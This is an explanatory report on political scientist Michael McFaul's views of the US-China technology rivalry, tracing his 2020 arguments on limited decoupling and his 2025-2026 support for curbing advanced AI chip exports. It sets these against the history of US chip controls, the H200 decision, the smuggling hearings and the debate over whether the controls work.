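# Michael McFaul on AI and the technological rivalry between the United States and China

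## Who is Michael McFaul, and what is the policy dispute he is commenting on?

Michael McFaul is an American political scientist at Stanford University and a former US ambassador to Russia. He writes about how democracies and autocracies compete, and his most recent book treats both China and Russia as rivals of the United States. Technology is part of the US rivalry with China. American companies design the best chips for artificial intelligence (AI), and Chinese companies want them. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted their sale to China, relaxed some of the restrictions and then tightened others. McFaul comments on this dispute as a scholar of foreign policy.

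### Career and field

McFaul grew up in Montana, studied international relations and Slavic languages at Stanford, and finished a doctorate at Oxford in 1991. According to his Stanford faculty biography, *Michael McFaul*, he joined the faculty in 1995 and later spent five years in the Obama administration. He was senior director for Russia and Eurasia at the National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy staff, from 2009 to 2012, and ambassador to Russia from 2012 to 2014. He has been a senior fellow at the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford, since 2003 (*Vita*, 2026). He also directed the university's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies from 2015 until the end of 2025, when Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, succeeded him.

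Most of McFaul's career has concerned Russia. "I'm not a China expert," he told the journalist Brent Crane in June 2026, in a conversation he republished as *My Interview with The Wire China* (2026). He first visited China in the late 1980s, used it as a case for comparison in a Stanford course on post-communist economies, and spent the summers of 2015, 2019 and 2023 teaching and doing research at Stanford's centre at Peking University. In *Reflections on Writing Autocrats vs. Democrats*, he adds that he does not read Mandarin, that he relied heavily on China specialists who write in English, and that he feels much less sure of his reading of Xi Jinping than of his reading of Vladimir Putin. This uncertainty matters to the dispute over chips because predicting how Beijing will respond to an American export ban partly means predicting what Xi will decide.

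McFaul studies political regimes and great powers rather than AI engineering. In *Five Lessons on How the World's Great Powers Compete, and Why*, published by CDDRL, a Stanford research centre on democracy and development, he explains relations among the United States, China and Russia through the balance of power between them, their types of regime and their individual leaders. He attributes the present confrontation with China to the combination of its power, its autocratic government and a leader with global ambitions, and thinks a democratic China would probably mean less conflict. He treats technology mostly as part of power, listing it with the military, the economy and education as a field in which the United States has to stay competitive.

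### Where he comments on technology

His longest treatment is in *Autocrats vs. Democrats* (October 2025), which combines history, a comparison of present-day power, and policy advice. He reposted the book's technology strategy on his Substack newsletter, McFaul's World, on 18 November 2026. An earlier article in *The Washington Quarterly* (Winter 2021) contains his recommendations from before the chip controls existed.

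McFaul's other outlets cover the subject less. American Purpose, a magazine on whose editorial board he has sat, described him as a monthly columnist for *The Washington Post*. The columns listed on his website include a case for electing Joe Biden and a report card on Donald Trump's foreign policy, which are about general politics and diplomacy. His interviews usually address whether the United States is in a new Cold War, as did *Mike McFaul on Autocrats vs Democrats*, an October 2025 podcast from CNAS, a Washington defence think tank. Great-power competition was also the theme of his Stanford interview for the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Meet Our Researchers*. These interviews are more useful for understanding his general framework than his positions on particular chips. He also appears on television as an analyst for MSNOW and has an account on X, which he used as ambassador when it was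 still Twitter.

*2025 Year in Review*, McFaul's summary of his year's work, suggests that technology was a small part of it. He went through his newspaper and magazine articles on Ukraine, Putin's ideology, Trump's dealings with autocrats, the closing of American aid and broadcasting agencies, Venezuela, and Russia's position in the Middle East. He described none of them as being about chips or AI. Near the end, he wrote that he was about to start a programme on great-power competition at Stanford, where he planned to do more research on how technology affects the contest between the United States and China.

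Michael McFaul is a different person from Cole McFaul, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The press often quotes Cole McFaul on chips, as in CSET's *Trump gives Nvidia green light to sell advanced AI chips to China* (2025).

### What the chips do, and why a government would restrict them

Advanced AI chips are the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. Training a model means adjusting billions of internal numbers using enormous amounts of data, and running it means doing a large calculation for every answer. Both jobs can be split into simple operations done at the same time, which graphics processing units (GPUs) do well. A large model needs far more than one chip, so data centres wire thousands of them together, and the speed of the links between chips matters as well as the speed of each chip.

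The American case for restricting chip sales to China starts from the military. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which the best commercial AI is always available to the armed forces. The Obama administration had tried a narrower approach in 2015, when it stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres. The centres bought them through shell companies, and one, the National University of Defense Technology, went on building leading supercomputers with the banned processors. The argument is that if the military cannot be separated from other customers, the only way to keep the chips from it is to stop selling them to China at all.

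The main objection is that every order Nvidia, the leading AI chip designer, loses in China can go to a Chinese competitor, giving it the money and customers it needs to catch up. CSIS accepted this reasoning for restrictions on chips alone, but replied that the Biden administration had also restricted chip-design software, chipmaking machines, and the components of those machines, so that Chinese firms would struggle to make the chips they could no longer buy.

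The dispute has continued in much the same terms. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports that some people want controls on advanced chips removed, partly because sales might keep Chinese companies reliant on American suppliers. Others reply that the sales would fill gaps China cannot yet fill for itself. Much depends on whether Beijing would let that reliance last. Since 2014, long before the controls, China has had a policy of building a world-leading chip industry, and it restricts foreign firms' access to its market as its own firms improve. That history weakens the claim that the controls caused China's drive for self-reliance, though they may well have sped it up.

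### Four terms

Export controls are government rules that forbid the sale of listed goods and know-how to certain countries or buyers, or require a licence for it. Most of the chip rules require a licence, which the seller applies for at the Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the US Commerce Department. The bureau's standing policy on an application may be a "presumption of denial", which means the seller should expect a refusal, or "case-by-case review", in which officials weigh each application. Much of the argument since 2025 has been about moving particular chips from the first policy to the second.

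Decoupling, which is broader, means cutting trade, investment, research or technology ties between two economies. A chip ban decouples them in one product. Engagement means sustained dealings with a rival's government and society through diplomacy, trade, study and research. Containment means limiting a rival's power and influence without going to war.

McFaul does not use the last two terms as opposites. In the CDDRL piece, he says containing China should be a central aim of American foreign policy for decades. In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* (2026), the Substack repost, he rejects both "complete containment" and complete cooperation. Containment, as he uses the word, comes in degrees, so readers cannot infer from his support for it which ties he would cut.

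### US chip policy, October 2022 to December 2026

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration began to require a licence for chips that exceeded both 300 trillion operations per second of processing and 600 gigabytes per second in the link to other chips. Officials announced a presumption of denial, which CSIS pointed out made the requirement a ban in practice. Because the rule covered only chips that crossed both thresholds, Nvidia cut the link speed of its restricted chips to 400 gigabytes per second and offered the new versions to China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. In 2023 the Commerce Department ended this workaround by counting a chip's total processing performance. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had fewer processing cores but fast memory, making it suited to running AI models that were already trained.

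The second Trump administration's policy began to shift back and forth with the H20. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia to apply for a licence to sell the chip in China, which stopped the trade. In August it approved sales of the H20 and a comparable chip from AMD, Nvidia's American competitor, in return for 15% of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service said the payment might conflict with the Constitution's ban on taxing exports and with a statute against charging fees for export licences. Some former officials objected that a national-security decision had become something to trade for revenue or concessions. Beijing responded to the approval by raising security concerns about the H20.

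News broke on 8 December 2025 that Trump would let Nvidia and other American chipmakers sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. The regulation followed on 15 January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and its equivalents from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, with a ceiling of 21,000 on the bureau's measure of processing performance. An exporter had to show that American customers would not wait longer for their orders, keep shipments to China and Macau to at most half of what it shipped for use in the United States, and have an independent American laboratory test the chips. The buyer had to screen anyone using them remotely. Sales to Chinese-owned companies in third countries still faced a presumption of denial.

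Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Shortly afterwards, Reuters reported that Washington had cleared H200 chip sales to about ten large Chinese technology firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Froman (2026) noted in *Beyond Taiwan, a 'Decent Peace' at the Trump-Xi Summit* that the Chinese were also debating whether those firms should buy American chips or have to buy from Huawei. McFaul spoke at a Stanford conference on US-China relations in Beijing within days of the summit.

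Instead of buying the chips, a Chinese company could rent time on them in a data centre abroad. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department filed a rule to restrict this, effective three days later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the purpose is to keep remote computing from becoming a way round the existing restrictions. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone supplying chips to a data centre, wherever it is, needs a licence if they know it will provide companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. At January's ceiling of 21,000 units per chip, that is roughly 570 chips, a small number for a company training large models.

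The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the ground that buyers there are more likely than usual to pass them on. American-owned buyers are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. The rule's authorship is odd because the bureau said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). McFaul put his technology strategy back online two days after the filing, as Trump was travelling to China again.

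By then Congress was looking into smuggling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The senators were particularly interested in Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips. Huang said in his written testimony that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so, and that he believed Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

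It is still unknown how many chips reached China this way. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), Chris McGuire, a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, considers this the most important question the hearings left open. He thinks there were warning signs. Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after a newly formed Singapore owner took it over and about three weeks after Washington barred sales to Chinese-headquartered companies everywhere. It ended that year with $5.7 million in cash, then raised billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips. Suppliers needed no licence because the customer was Singaporean on paper. This shows how much the controls depended on sellers checking who their customers were, though it doesn't prove that Nvidia knew of any diversion.

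*Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), which the research firm Rhodium Group published the day before the hearing, describes Washington as choosing between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them strictly, with a middle path more likely than either. McGuire expects Congress to pass three measures by the end of the year that would push towards enforcement. One would write into law, for at least 18 months, the restrictions on selling China Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are more advanced than the H200. Another would tighten controls on the machines China needs to make its own advanced chips.

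## What did he recommend on China and technology up to early 2021?

Before 2021 McFaul wrote about China occasionally, mostly as a rival power and political system, and seldom about its technology. Most of what he recommended on technology is in one article, published online in December 2020, almost two years before the first chip controls. He wanted the United States to cut some of its economic ties with China, spread others across more countries, and keep the rest.

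### Columns and essays, 2017 to 2020

In November 2017, McFaul warned Beijing in his Washington Post column, under the headline *China has arrived. That doesn't mean it should dismiss the United States*. The summary line was about why Xi Jinping shouldn't underestimate the US.

By July 2019, the summer of his second stay at Peking University, McFaul was worried about the American side. *China is winning the ideological battle with the U.S.* (2019) began with three beliefs, quoted at length in Democracy Digest's *Strategic Competition*, that had reassured admirers of American democracy. The first was that China had grown by nearly 10% a year for four decades by liberalising its economy, and so becoming more like the United States. The second was that growth would eventually bring political freedom. The third was that Chinese people who got to know the United States seemed to admire it.

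McFaul thought all three beliefs looked much weaker than they had a few years before. Xi had slowed market reform and given the state and the party more say over companies. Economic growth had not led to demand for democracy. From his encounters with dozens, perhaps hundreds, of Chinese students and scholars, McFaul had the impression (he stressed that it was only an impression) that the United States was losing people who once admired it. He recommended that the United States renew democracy at home and lead the liberal order abroad again.

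He also disliked how Americans were arguing about China. At a Stanford forum that September, he complained about sweeping generalisations and asked what data supported them, according to Stanford News' *Open trade is crucial for innovation, global competition* (2019). In The China Project's podcast *Former U.S. ambassador Michael McFaul on democracy promotion in Russia and China*, recorded that December, he explained why China requires a very different policy from Russia.

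The main technology disputes of these years were over the telecoms company Huawei, the 5G mobile networks it was building, and the video app TikTok. In May 2019 the Trump administration put Huawei on the Entity List, which restricts a foreign company's access to American technology. CNAS's *The 5G Fight Is Bigger Than Huawei* (2019) warned that a badly implemented ban could be a Pyrrhic victory. McFaul seems to have stayed mostly out of these disputes. None of the Post columns that his website lists for 2017, the first half of 2018, or July 2019 to autumn 2020 mentions Huawei, 5G or TikTok in its headline or summary. The one technology piece that stands out among his listed articles from 2018 is about Russia's missed chance of a technological breakthrough.

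He came closest to addressing these disputes in August 2020, a few days after Trump signed orders against TikTok and another Chinese app, WeChat. In *Xi Jinping Is Not Stalin*, which Majalla reprinted from Foreign Affairs, he listed "bans on Chinese technology and apps" alongside sanctions on officials and the expulsion of Chinese journalists and students, and wrote that all of them seemed partly designed to speed up a cold war. He named no company and didn't say which bans he would lift. He also asked whether freedom was really under assault if Laos or Rwanda imported Chinese internet equipment. He worried that by trying to contain China everywhere, Washington might fail to contain it where vital American interests were at stake.

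### The comparison with the Cold War

The December article, *Cold War Lessons and Fallacies for US-China Relations Today* (2020), developed the same argument in the Winter 2021 issue of *The Washington Quarterly*. Senior Trump officials had described China in Cold War terms over the summer. McFaul thought the analogy distorted more than it explained, but he didn't reject it entirely. He compared the US-Soviet and US-China rivalries on power, ideology, interdependence and bilateral cooperation, and asked what Washington had got right and wrong during the Cold War.

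He saw two countries dominating the world again. The United States was still ahead militarily, spending $738 billion on defence in 2020 to China's $178.2 billion. He cautioned that these totals are hard to compare, because the American one includes health care and pensions, and some of China's nominally commercial spending serves the military. The United States also had many allies, while China's only formal one was North Korea. But China's economy was a far greater challenge than the Soviet economy had ever been, and he called this the most important difference between the two rivalries. He didn't assume that China would keep growing, because the Soviet Union had seemed to be catching up with the United States in 1975 and collapsed about fifteen years later.

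McFaul thought the American and Chinese systems threatened each other ideologically just by existing, as the American and Soviet systems had in the Cold War. But China was doing much less to spread its system than the Soviet Union had. It had not armed insurgents or imposed communism on another country by force. Chinese companies did export surveillance and facial-recognition technology that helps autocrats stay in power, but dozens of democracies were buying it too, and American companies also sold such technology to autocracies. McFaul therefore wanted Washington to concentrate on essential interests, such as Taiwan's de facto borders and free navigation in Asia, and stop treating every Chinese investment abroad as an American loss.

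The analogy is weakest on economic interdependence. Soviet trade stayed mostly within the communist bloc, and the Soviet Union never joined the International Monetary Fund or the World Bank. China grew rich by joining the world economy. McFaul thought its leaders might well want to reform the international economic system rather than destroy it, and he wanted American diplomats to find out by working with them inside that system's institutions.

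He pointed out that Washington and Moscow cooperated during the Cold War, signing arms treaties and helping eradicate smallpox even while they backed opposite sides in wars. He didn't think better relations should be a goal in themselves. He thought talking to a hostile government was useful because it gives you better information about its intentions and capabilities.

He concluded that American policy would have to mix containment with engagement for decades, because neither alone would end the rivalry. Détente had not ended the rivalry with Moscow in the 1970s. He also did not expect pressure to bring down the Chinese Communist Party. He denied that the United States had caused the Soviet collapse by outspending Moscow, and noted that digital technology gives Chinese leaders means of control that Soviet leaders never had.

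McFaul admitted that the hard part is knowing when to contain China and when to engage it. On the January 2021 War on the Rocks podcast *Capitol Breach and Cold War Lessons for Sino-U.S. Ties*, the hosts asked whether Washington could carry out such a sophisticated strategy, or whether domestic politics would push it to extremes. Their worry is fair, because a "mix" gives officials little guidance until someone decides which ties call for containment and which for engagement.

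### Which economic ties to cut

On trade, McFaul called for "limited decoupling and comprehensive diversification". In digital infrastructure and pharmaceutical production, he thought national security required deeper decoupling. In textiles and electronic components, he preferred diversification, which means buying from more countries so that no single one can cut off the supply. In other sectors, which he didn't name, he thought trade and investment could continue or even grow, benefiting both countries.

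It isn't clear which category advanced AI chips would have fallen into. They are electronic components, but the data centres that use them are digital infrastructure, and he gave no test for separating the categories beyond national security. His examples are mostly about what Americans buy from China, whereas the chip controls restrict what Americans sell there. The article therefore shows that he already accepted some decoupling on security grounds, but not that he had a position on chips. He later developed the idea into what he calls selective decoupling.

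He had several reasons for opposing a complete break. China still relied heavily on trade and investment with democracies, which gave the United States leverage. Trade also made war more expensive. Soviet leaders didn't have to worry about lost trade or investment when they invaded Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan, but Chinese leaders considering an attack on Taiwan would. (He said that interdependence generally restrains governments, not that it always does.)

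He also doubted that allies would go along. When Poland's communist government crushed the Solidarity movement in 1981, America's NATO allies were reluctant to impose extensive economic sanctions, and Soviet gas kept flowing to western Europe. McFaul reasoned that if Ronald Reagan couldn't get them to decouple after blatant aggression, no president was likely to get them to give up Chinese trade over a more abstract threat.

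These reasons are in tension. Trade deters an attack on Taiwan only if Beijing expects to lose that trade afterwards, and the gas episode is evidence that it might not. McFaul cites a 2019 McKinsey study that found China was the largest export market for 33 countries and the largest source of imports for 65. A break in trade would hurt those countries too, and Beijing knows it. The deterrent probably depends on the smaller number of rich democracies whose markets and technology China would struggle to replace.

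Although McFaul made a case for trade in the article, he also took a tougher line, advising American officials to spend less effort pressing Beijing for economic reform because reform would make China stronger in the long run. Leonid Brezhnev had expanded Soviet influence abroad while neglecting the economy at home, and the resulting stagnation eventually doomed the Soviet Union. If Beijing wanted to keep wasting subsidies on poorly performing state-owned companies, the United States might be better off letting it. In 2019 McFaul had listed Xi's turn back towards state-owned companies among the reasons Americans were discouraged, but he now saw it as an advantage for the United States.

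That advice works only for subsidies that are wasted. When subsidies produce competitive companies, as Beijing intends in chips, leaving them alone helps China. McFaul also wanted new international groupings to help contain China, and proposed joint technology projects among democracies.

### Military AI and Chinese students

McFaul thought China was rapidly closing the military gap in areas including drones, AI and cyber capabilities. He also worried that American planners would exaggerate the danger, as they had with the "missile gap", a nonexistent Soviet lead in nuclear missiles that many Americans feared around 1960. In his account, that fear led the United States to waste money on too many missiles in silos, which were usable only for striking first, when it should have put more of its weapons on submarines and aircraft. He wanted assessments of Chinese AI and autonomous weapons to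 be precise and sober to avoid a similar mistake.

McFaul wanted American forces to modernise again and was not arguing for less spending on military technology. He credited new technology with offsetting Soviet military power twice, through nuclear weapons at the start of the Cold War and through better-equipped conventional forces from the 1970s. He did not show that anyone was overestimating China's military AI in 2020. The missile gap is a reason to check such estimates, but it isn't evidence that a particular one is too high. Checking is also harder now. The United States settled the missile question by photographing Soviet launch sites from satellites, but photographs can't show what a military AI system can do, so an underestimate could go uncorrected for as long as an overestimate.

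His advice on Chinese students came from a similar dislike of exaggerated threats. In his August essay, *Xi Jinping Is Not Stalin*, he had asked whether Americans should treat every Chinese citizen in the country as a spy. In the December article, he wanted the intelligence agencies to get better at catching Chinese espionage, and also wanted policies that would attract Chinese students and give them incentives to stay, work and become citizens. China was sending more students to the United States than any other country, whereas only a handful of Soviet students had ever come. He thought trying to decouple completely in science and education would damage American research.

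This argument doesn't require the students to admire the United States, and in 2019 McFaul had begun to doubt that they did. An engineer who stays to work in California adds to American research whatever she thinks of American politics, so the economic case holds as long as graduates want to stay and Washington lets them. McFaul hadn't entirely given up the older hope, since he credited Cold War student exchanges with planting "seeds of liberalism".

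### Does Soviet gas tell us much about chips?

McFaul used the gas example to argue against cutting off all trade with China. He did not apply it to chips, so testing it on chips is an analysis of his argument rather than his own view.

Western Europe was buying Soviet gas, so giving it up meant finding another way to heat homes and run factories. With advanced chips, China is the buyer, so allied companies lose revenue if they stop selling, but their countries don't run short of anything. There are also very few sellers, so Washington needs to persuade only a handful of governments. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes Nvidia's advanced chips. Washington also has some leverage over these companies because they use American components and software. The Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of chipmaking machines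 in 2023.

Huawei is a closer parallel to gas, because there the allies were buying infrastructure from the rival. Wilson Quarterly's *Battlefield 5G* (2020) describes how Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, toured Europe in February 2019 warning allies that they might lose access to American intelligence if they let Chinese firms build their 5G networks. About a year later Britain rejected the warning, much as McFaul's argument would predict. But in July 2020 it reversed itself and ordered operators to remove Huawei's 5G equipment by 2027. New American rules had cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology, and British officials no longer trusted the security of whatever it would use instead. Conservative MPs had also been pressing for a ban, so the chip rules were not the only reason, but the rules seem to have had more effect than Pompeo's warning.

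The gas example is more useful for judging whether allies will maintain restrictions. Companies that give up Chinese customers lose money every year, and they complain to their governments. Europe cut most of its imports of Russian pipeline gas only after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The Chinese military's possible future use of AI is a much less visible threat, and McFaul's doubt that allies will bear large costs over abstract dangers applies to chips as well.

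## What does he now say about chip exports and Chinese AI, and what changed after 2020?

When McFaul published *Autocrats vs. Democrats* in October 2025, the United States had been restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China for three years. He supported the restrictions but still opposed a complete economic break. In his view, which he calls selective decoupling, the United States should cut ties that threaten its core security or economic interests and keep or even expand ties that benefit its economy. In his November 2026 repost, McFaul called this a "Goldilocks solution" and asked readers for comments because he was preparing to revise the book for its paperback edition.

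### Why he opposes a total break

McFaul writes that a sharp break with China would cost the American economy more than $1 trillion in sales over ten years. That is roughly $100 billion a year, or about 0.3 per cent of American output, and a government might accept the loss if it thought the threat was serious enough. His argument about jobs probably matters more. He thinks the United States outperforms other rich economies because its workers have become more productive, and that bringing back textile and plastics factories would push people into low-wage work.

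He also warns against decoupling the American and Chinese semiconductor industries, because it would hurt American companies and firms in friendly countries, above all Taiwan. He does favour the narrower step of withholding the best AI chips. He thinks some contact between American and Chinese AI researchers serves the world better than two disconnected blocs, but gives little detail about what that contact should involve.

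McFaul also thinks poor countries that rely on Chinese goods and investment won't join in. If Chinese firms offer them cheaper electric cars or AI models, or pay for their roads and airports, "lectures from Washington about the communist menace will fall on deaf ears". He still uses the Soviet gas example from his 2020 article, but he now has a better one. The United States and its allies could not isolate Russia, whose economy is much smaller than China's, even after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, so he expects little success against China in peacetime.

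He also worries that Washington might fail to organise effective sanctions even if Xi invaded Taiwan. This weakens the argument he has made since 2020 that trade deters an invasion by giving Beijing something to lose. His partial answer is that China imports vast amounts of fossil fuel, much of it on ships that an enemy could intercept in wartime, so the US Navy could inflict some of the economic damage without a sanctions coalition. But this only works if the United States is willing to fight, or at least to blockade.

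McFaul adds that the United States depends less on the Chinese economy than China depends on the global economy. The comparison is uneven because it sets American dependence on one country against Chinese dependence on all of them. Washington can use China's dependence as leverage only if other countries cooperate, and he doubts they will.

### What he would cut

McFaul includes advanced chips among the ties that require "complete decoupling", along with Chinese exports of fentanyl ingredients to Mexico and the admission of Chinese military and intelligence officers to American universities. But he uses a milder term for chips specifically, calling "curtailing" the export of the most sophisticated AI chips a worthy objective that the Biden administration began to pursue. Curtailing exports means reducing them, which might leave room for some licences.

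He also supports broader restrictions. He wants to stop all technology transfers, investments and research collaborations that help modernise the Chinese or Russian armed forces. He thinks American companies should not help China make breakthroughs in AI or quantum computing, especially ones that strengthen its military. He approves of the Biden administration's decision to stop internet-connected cars in the United States from sending data to China. He wants American AI companies to have room to compete, including those that develop open models, as long as this doesn't help DeepSeek's development or the Chinese military's targeting.

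The word "especially" means the prohibition also covers civilian work. Suppose an engineer at an American company and a professor in Beijing jointly publish a cheaper way of training language models. McFaul thinks this sort of contact benefits AI research, but it could also assist a Chinese breakthrough. He doesn't explain how to decide whether such work should be allowed. China's policy of military-civil fusion makes it less useful to ask whether the work is military.

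### Would his rule bar the H200?

Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China is a useful test of McFaul's rule. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations media briefing described the H200 as the best chip of Nvidia's previous generation. It was not as good as the Blackwell chip, which Trump had decided not to sell to China, but it was six times better than the best chip China could get at the time. The speaker also said China had no plans to make an equally good chip for two years.

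McFaul doesn't specify which chips count as "most sophisticated." If he means only the newest generation, Nvidia can sell the H200 to China, and each new generation will make the previous one exportable. If he means any chip far better than what China can get elsewhere, Nvidia can't sell the H200 there.

His approval of Biden's policy suggests the stricter one, because the H200 faced a presumption of denial until January 2026. His statement that American companies should not assist Chinese AI breakthroughs also suggests it. Taken literally, that statement would also rule out exporting much weaker chips, such as the H800 that DeepSeek used.

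A numerical threshold would be clearer, but companies design chips to fall just below such limits, a practice the chip-policy researcher Lennart Heim called "the typical game" on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*. The H20, for example, had fast memory because the rules did not limit memory speed. A looser standard like McFaul's would let officials refuse such a chip, but it would also let a more permissive administration approve nearly anything.

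McFaul couldn't have discussed the H200 decision in the book, because Trump announced it about six weeks after publication. He doesn't seem to have named the H20 or the H200 in his later pieces either, but his comments on the Nvidia scandal in late 2026 make his view fairly clear.

The scandal concerned Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, who used to run Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for diverting Nvidia chips to China. Cameron (2026) reports in *Nvidia Scandal Puts Trump Allies at Odds Ahead of Lutnick Testimony* that some American intelligence officials suspect she was an asset of China's Ministry of State Security. Beijing denies this. Jensen Huang told senators that he did not believe she was a spy and had never given her confidential information. He resigned from Nvidia in the autumn, and the company reinstated him in late November after Trump intervened.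 The scandal also divided the cabinet, and Schifrin describes the public fight between the treasury and commerce secretaries in *Bessent accuses Lutnick of failing to prevent China from obtaining Nvidia chips* (2026).

In his newsletter *November 2026*, McFaul wrote that any president should treat the prospect of China getting the most advanced American chips as a major security concern. He criticised Trump for not raising the reports of illegal exports at that month's summit with Xi. He also compared Trump's intervention at Nvidia to Soviet practice, in which political leaders decided who ran enterprises.

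Two days later he criticised the legal sales too, in *Trump's Foreign Policy of One* (2026), an article for The Dispatch. He objected that Trump had loosened restrictions on "some of [Nvidia's] most advanced chips". He wrote that the chips accelerate China's AI development and strengthen its armed forces. The H200 is the most powerful Nvidia chip that Trump has approved for China, so McFaul would presumably bar it.

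He urged Congress to reverse the policy by passing four bills: the Chip Security Act, the Remote Access Security Act, the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act. He says they would together expand controls on sophisticated chips, chipmaking equipment and access to remote data centres. These proposals are more specific than anything in the book extract. The Commerce Department had already restricted remote access by regulation in November, though Dent (2026), in *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test*, thought the new rules left significant loopholes. A law would also be harder for a president to undo than a regulation.

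### Do the controls work?

McFaul thinks Trump relaxed the controls because he puts his friendship with Xi above the national interest. He asks "how else can one explain" the decision. But the administration had given another explanation. David Sacks, who led its AI policy, argued that selling advanced American chips to China would discourage Huawei and other Chinese companies from redoubling their efforts to catch up, according to BusinessWorld's *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*. Personal motives may still have mattered, but McFaul needs to answer Sacks's argument.

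The argument for keeping China dependent on Nvidia is uncomfortable for McFaul because it resembles his own. He wants China to remain dependent on trade with the United States so that Beijing has something to lose. He could reply that chips, unlike soybeans, add to the military power he wants to restrain, and that Beijing won't let the dependence last.

Good evidence supports the second reply. After Washington allowed sales of the H20 in 2025, Beijing told Chinese companies to stop buying it. Semafor's *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* points out that this spared Huawei competition from the H20. Rhodium Group thought the plan to keep China dependent on American AI technology was incompatible with Beijing's aim of ending such dependence. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, called Sacks's idea a "fantasy".

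The strongest argument against the controls is that they make China build its own chip industry faster. Rhodium Group doubts Trump's approach, but it says the Biden-era controls "turbocharged" China's push for self-reliance. Imran Khalid, in *The Chip War with China Is Failing* (2026), cites an analysis that found Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment had reached a level that would have seemed implausible a few years earlier. He adds that Huawei is building factories in Shenzhen to make 7-nanometre chips on a commercial scale, possibly in 2026. That would be real progress, although TSMC was already mass-producing them in 2018.

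McFaul accepts part of this objection. He still supports the controls, but concedes that they led the Chinese Communist Party to put more resources into chips. He doesn't estimate how much faster China is advancing as a result, or say how much would be too much.

Some of that spending would probably have happened without the controls. *Trump Is Helping China Realize Its Dream of A.I. Dominance*, a New York Times opinion essay from December 2025, cites reports that China would invest another $70 billion in domestic chip production. The reports came within days of Trump's decision to loosen the controls. The essay also cites a report in the Global Times, which the Chinese Communist Party controls, that Chinese companies would use Nvidia's advanced chips only until they could switch to domestic ones. So selling more chips now may not slow China's programme much. This doesn't show that the controls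 had no effect on the programme, since Chinese planners have good reason to expect Washington to cut off supply again after doing so once.

One benefit of the controls is that Chinese AI companies are short of computing power. The New York Times essay says that Chinese companies jumped at the chance to buy the H200, which they would hardly have done if Huawei's chips were as good. In May 2026, ChinaTalk's *Prestige on the Cheap* described Beijing as struggling with limited computing power while refusing even the Nvidia chips that Washington had approved. Beijing seems willing, at least for now, to slow its AI companies down to help its chipmakers. A 2026 commentary in Asia Times argues that the controls are slowing China's chip industry without killing it, as they were designed to do.

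Much of the disagreement is about time frame. Semafor's report on the H200 decision includes the view that export controls help in the short term but do little in the long term. A separate Semafor analysis concludes that they have undoubtedly helped American AI, even if they sped up China's independence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) notes that Washington has never settled what the controls should ultimately achieve or how to measure their success. Huawei's factories are evidence of failure if the goal is to stop China from ever making advanced chips, but China's shortage of computing power is evidence of success if the goal is a lead of several years.

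McFaul appears to want the United States to keep a lead over China. According to MS NOW's summary of his November interview, he said that China is way behind on chips and that the United States needs to keep it behind. But he also expects the rivalry to last for decades, and a lead of a few years isn't worth much over that period unless it produces some lasting advantage. It might, if the country with the best AI could use it to develop the next generation sooner. He needs an argument like this, but he doesn't make one in his discussion of chips.

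The second drawback he concedes is Chinese trade retaliation. In his 2025 post *Trump's Irrational and Ineffective Policy Toward China*, McFaul describes how Xi stopped exports of critical minerals that American high-tech and military companies desperately needed. Xi was responding to Trump's tariffs, but Beijing could respond to chip controls in the same way. Each new restriction therefore risks harming the American industries that McFaul wants to strengthen.

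Selling chips also has drawbacks, including one that McFaul doesn't raise. According to CSIS's *Export Controls*, some analysts worry that Nvidia would make H200s for China with manufacturing capacity it could have used for American customers. The January rule's condition about American orders is meant to prevent this, but officials will find it hard to check compliance if demand for AI chips exceeds supply.

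### How his position compares with 2020

The table compares McFaul's 2020 article and essays with the book and his writing since.

| Question | 2020 | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Should the United States break completely with China's economy? | No | No |
| When should it cut a tie? | When national security requires it | When the tie threatens core security or economic interests |
| Should it sell China advanced AI chips? | No stated position | Not the most sophisticated ones |
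| How should it view Chinese state spending on industry? | Let Beijing waste money on weak state companies | Extra spending on chips is a cost of the controls |
| What about students and researchers? | Attract Chinese students and get better at catching spies | Exclude military and intelligence officers, end research that helps the military, keep some contact in AI |
| How strong is China in AI? | Closing the military gap quickly, but Americans may exaggerate | Stronger than he expected when he began the book |

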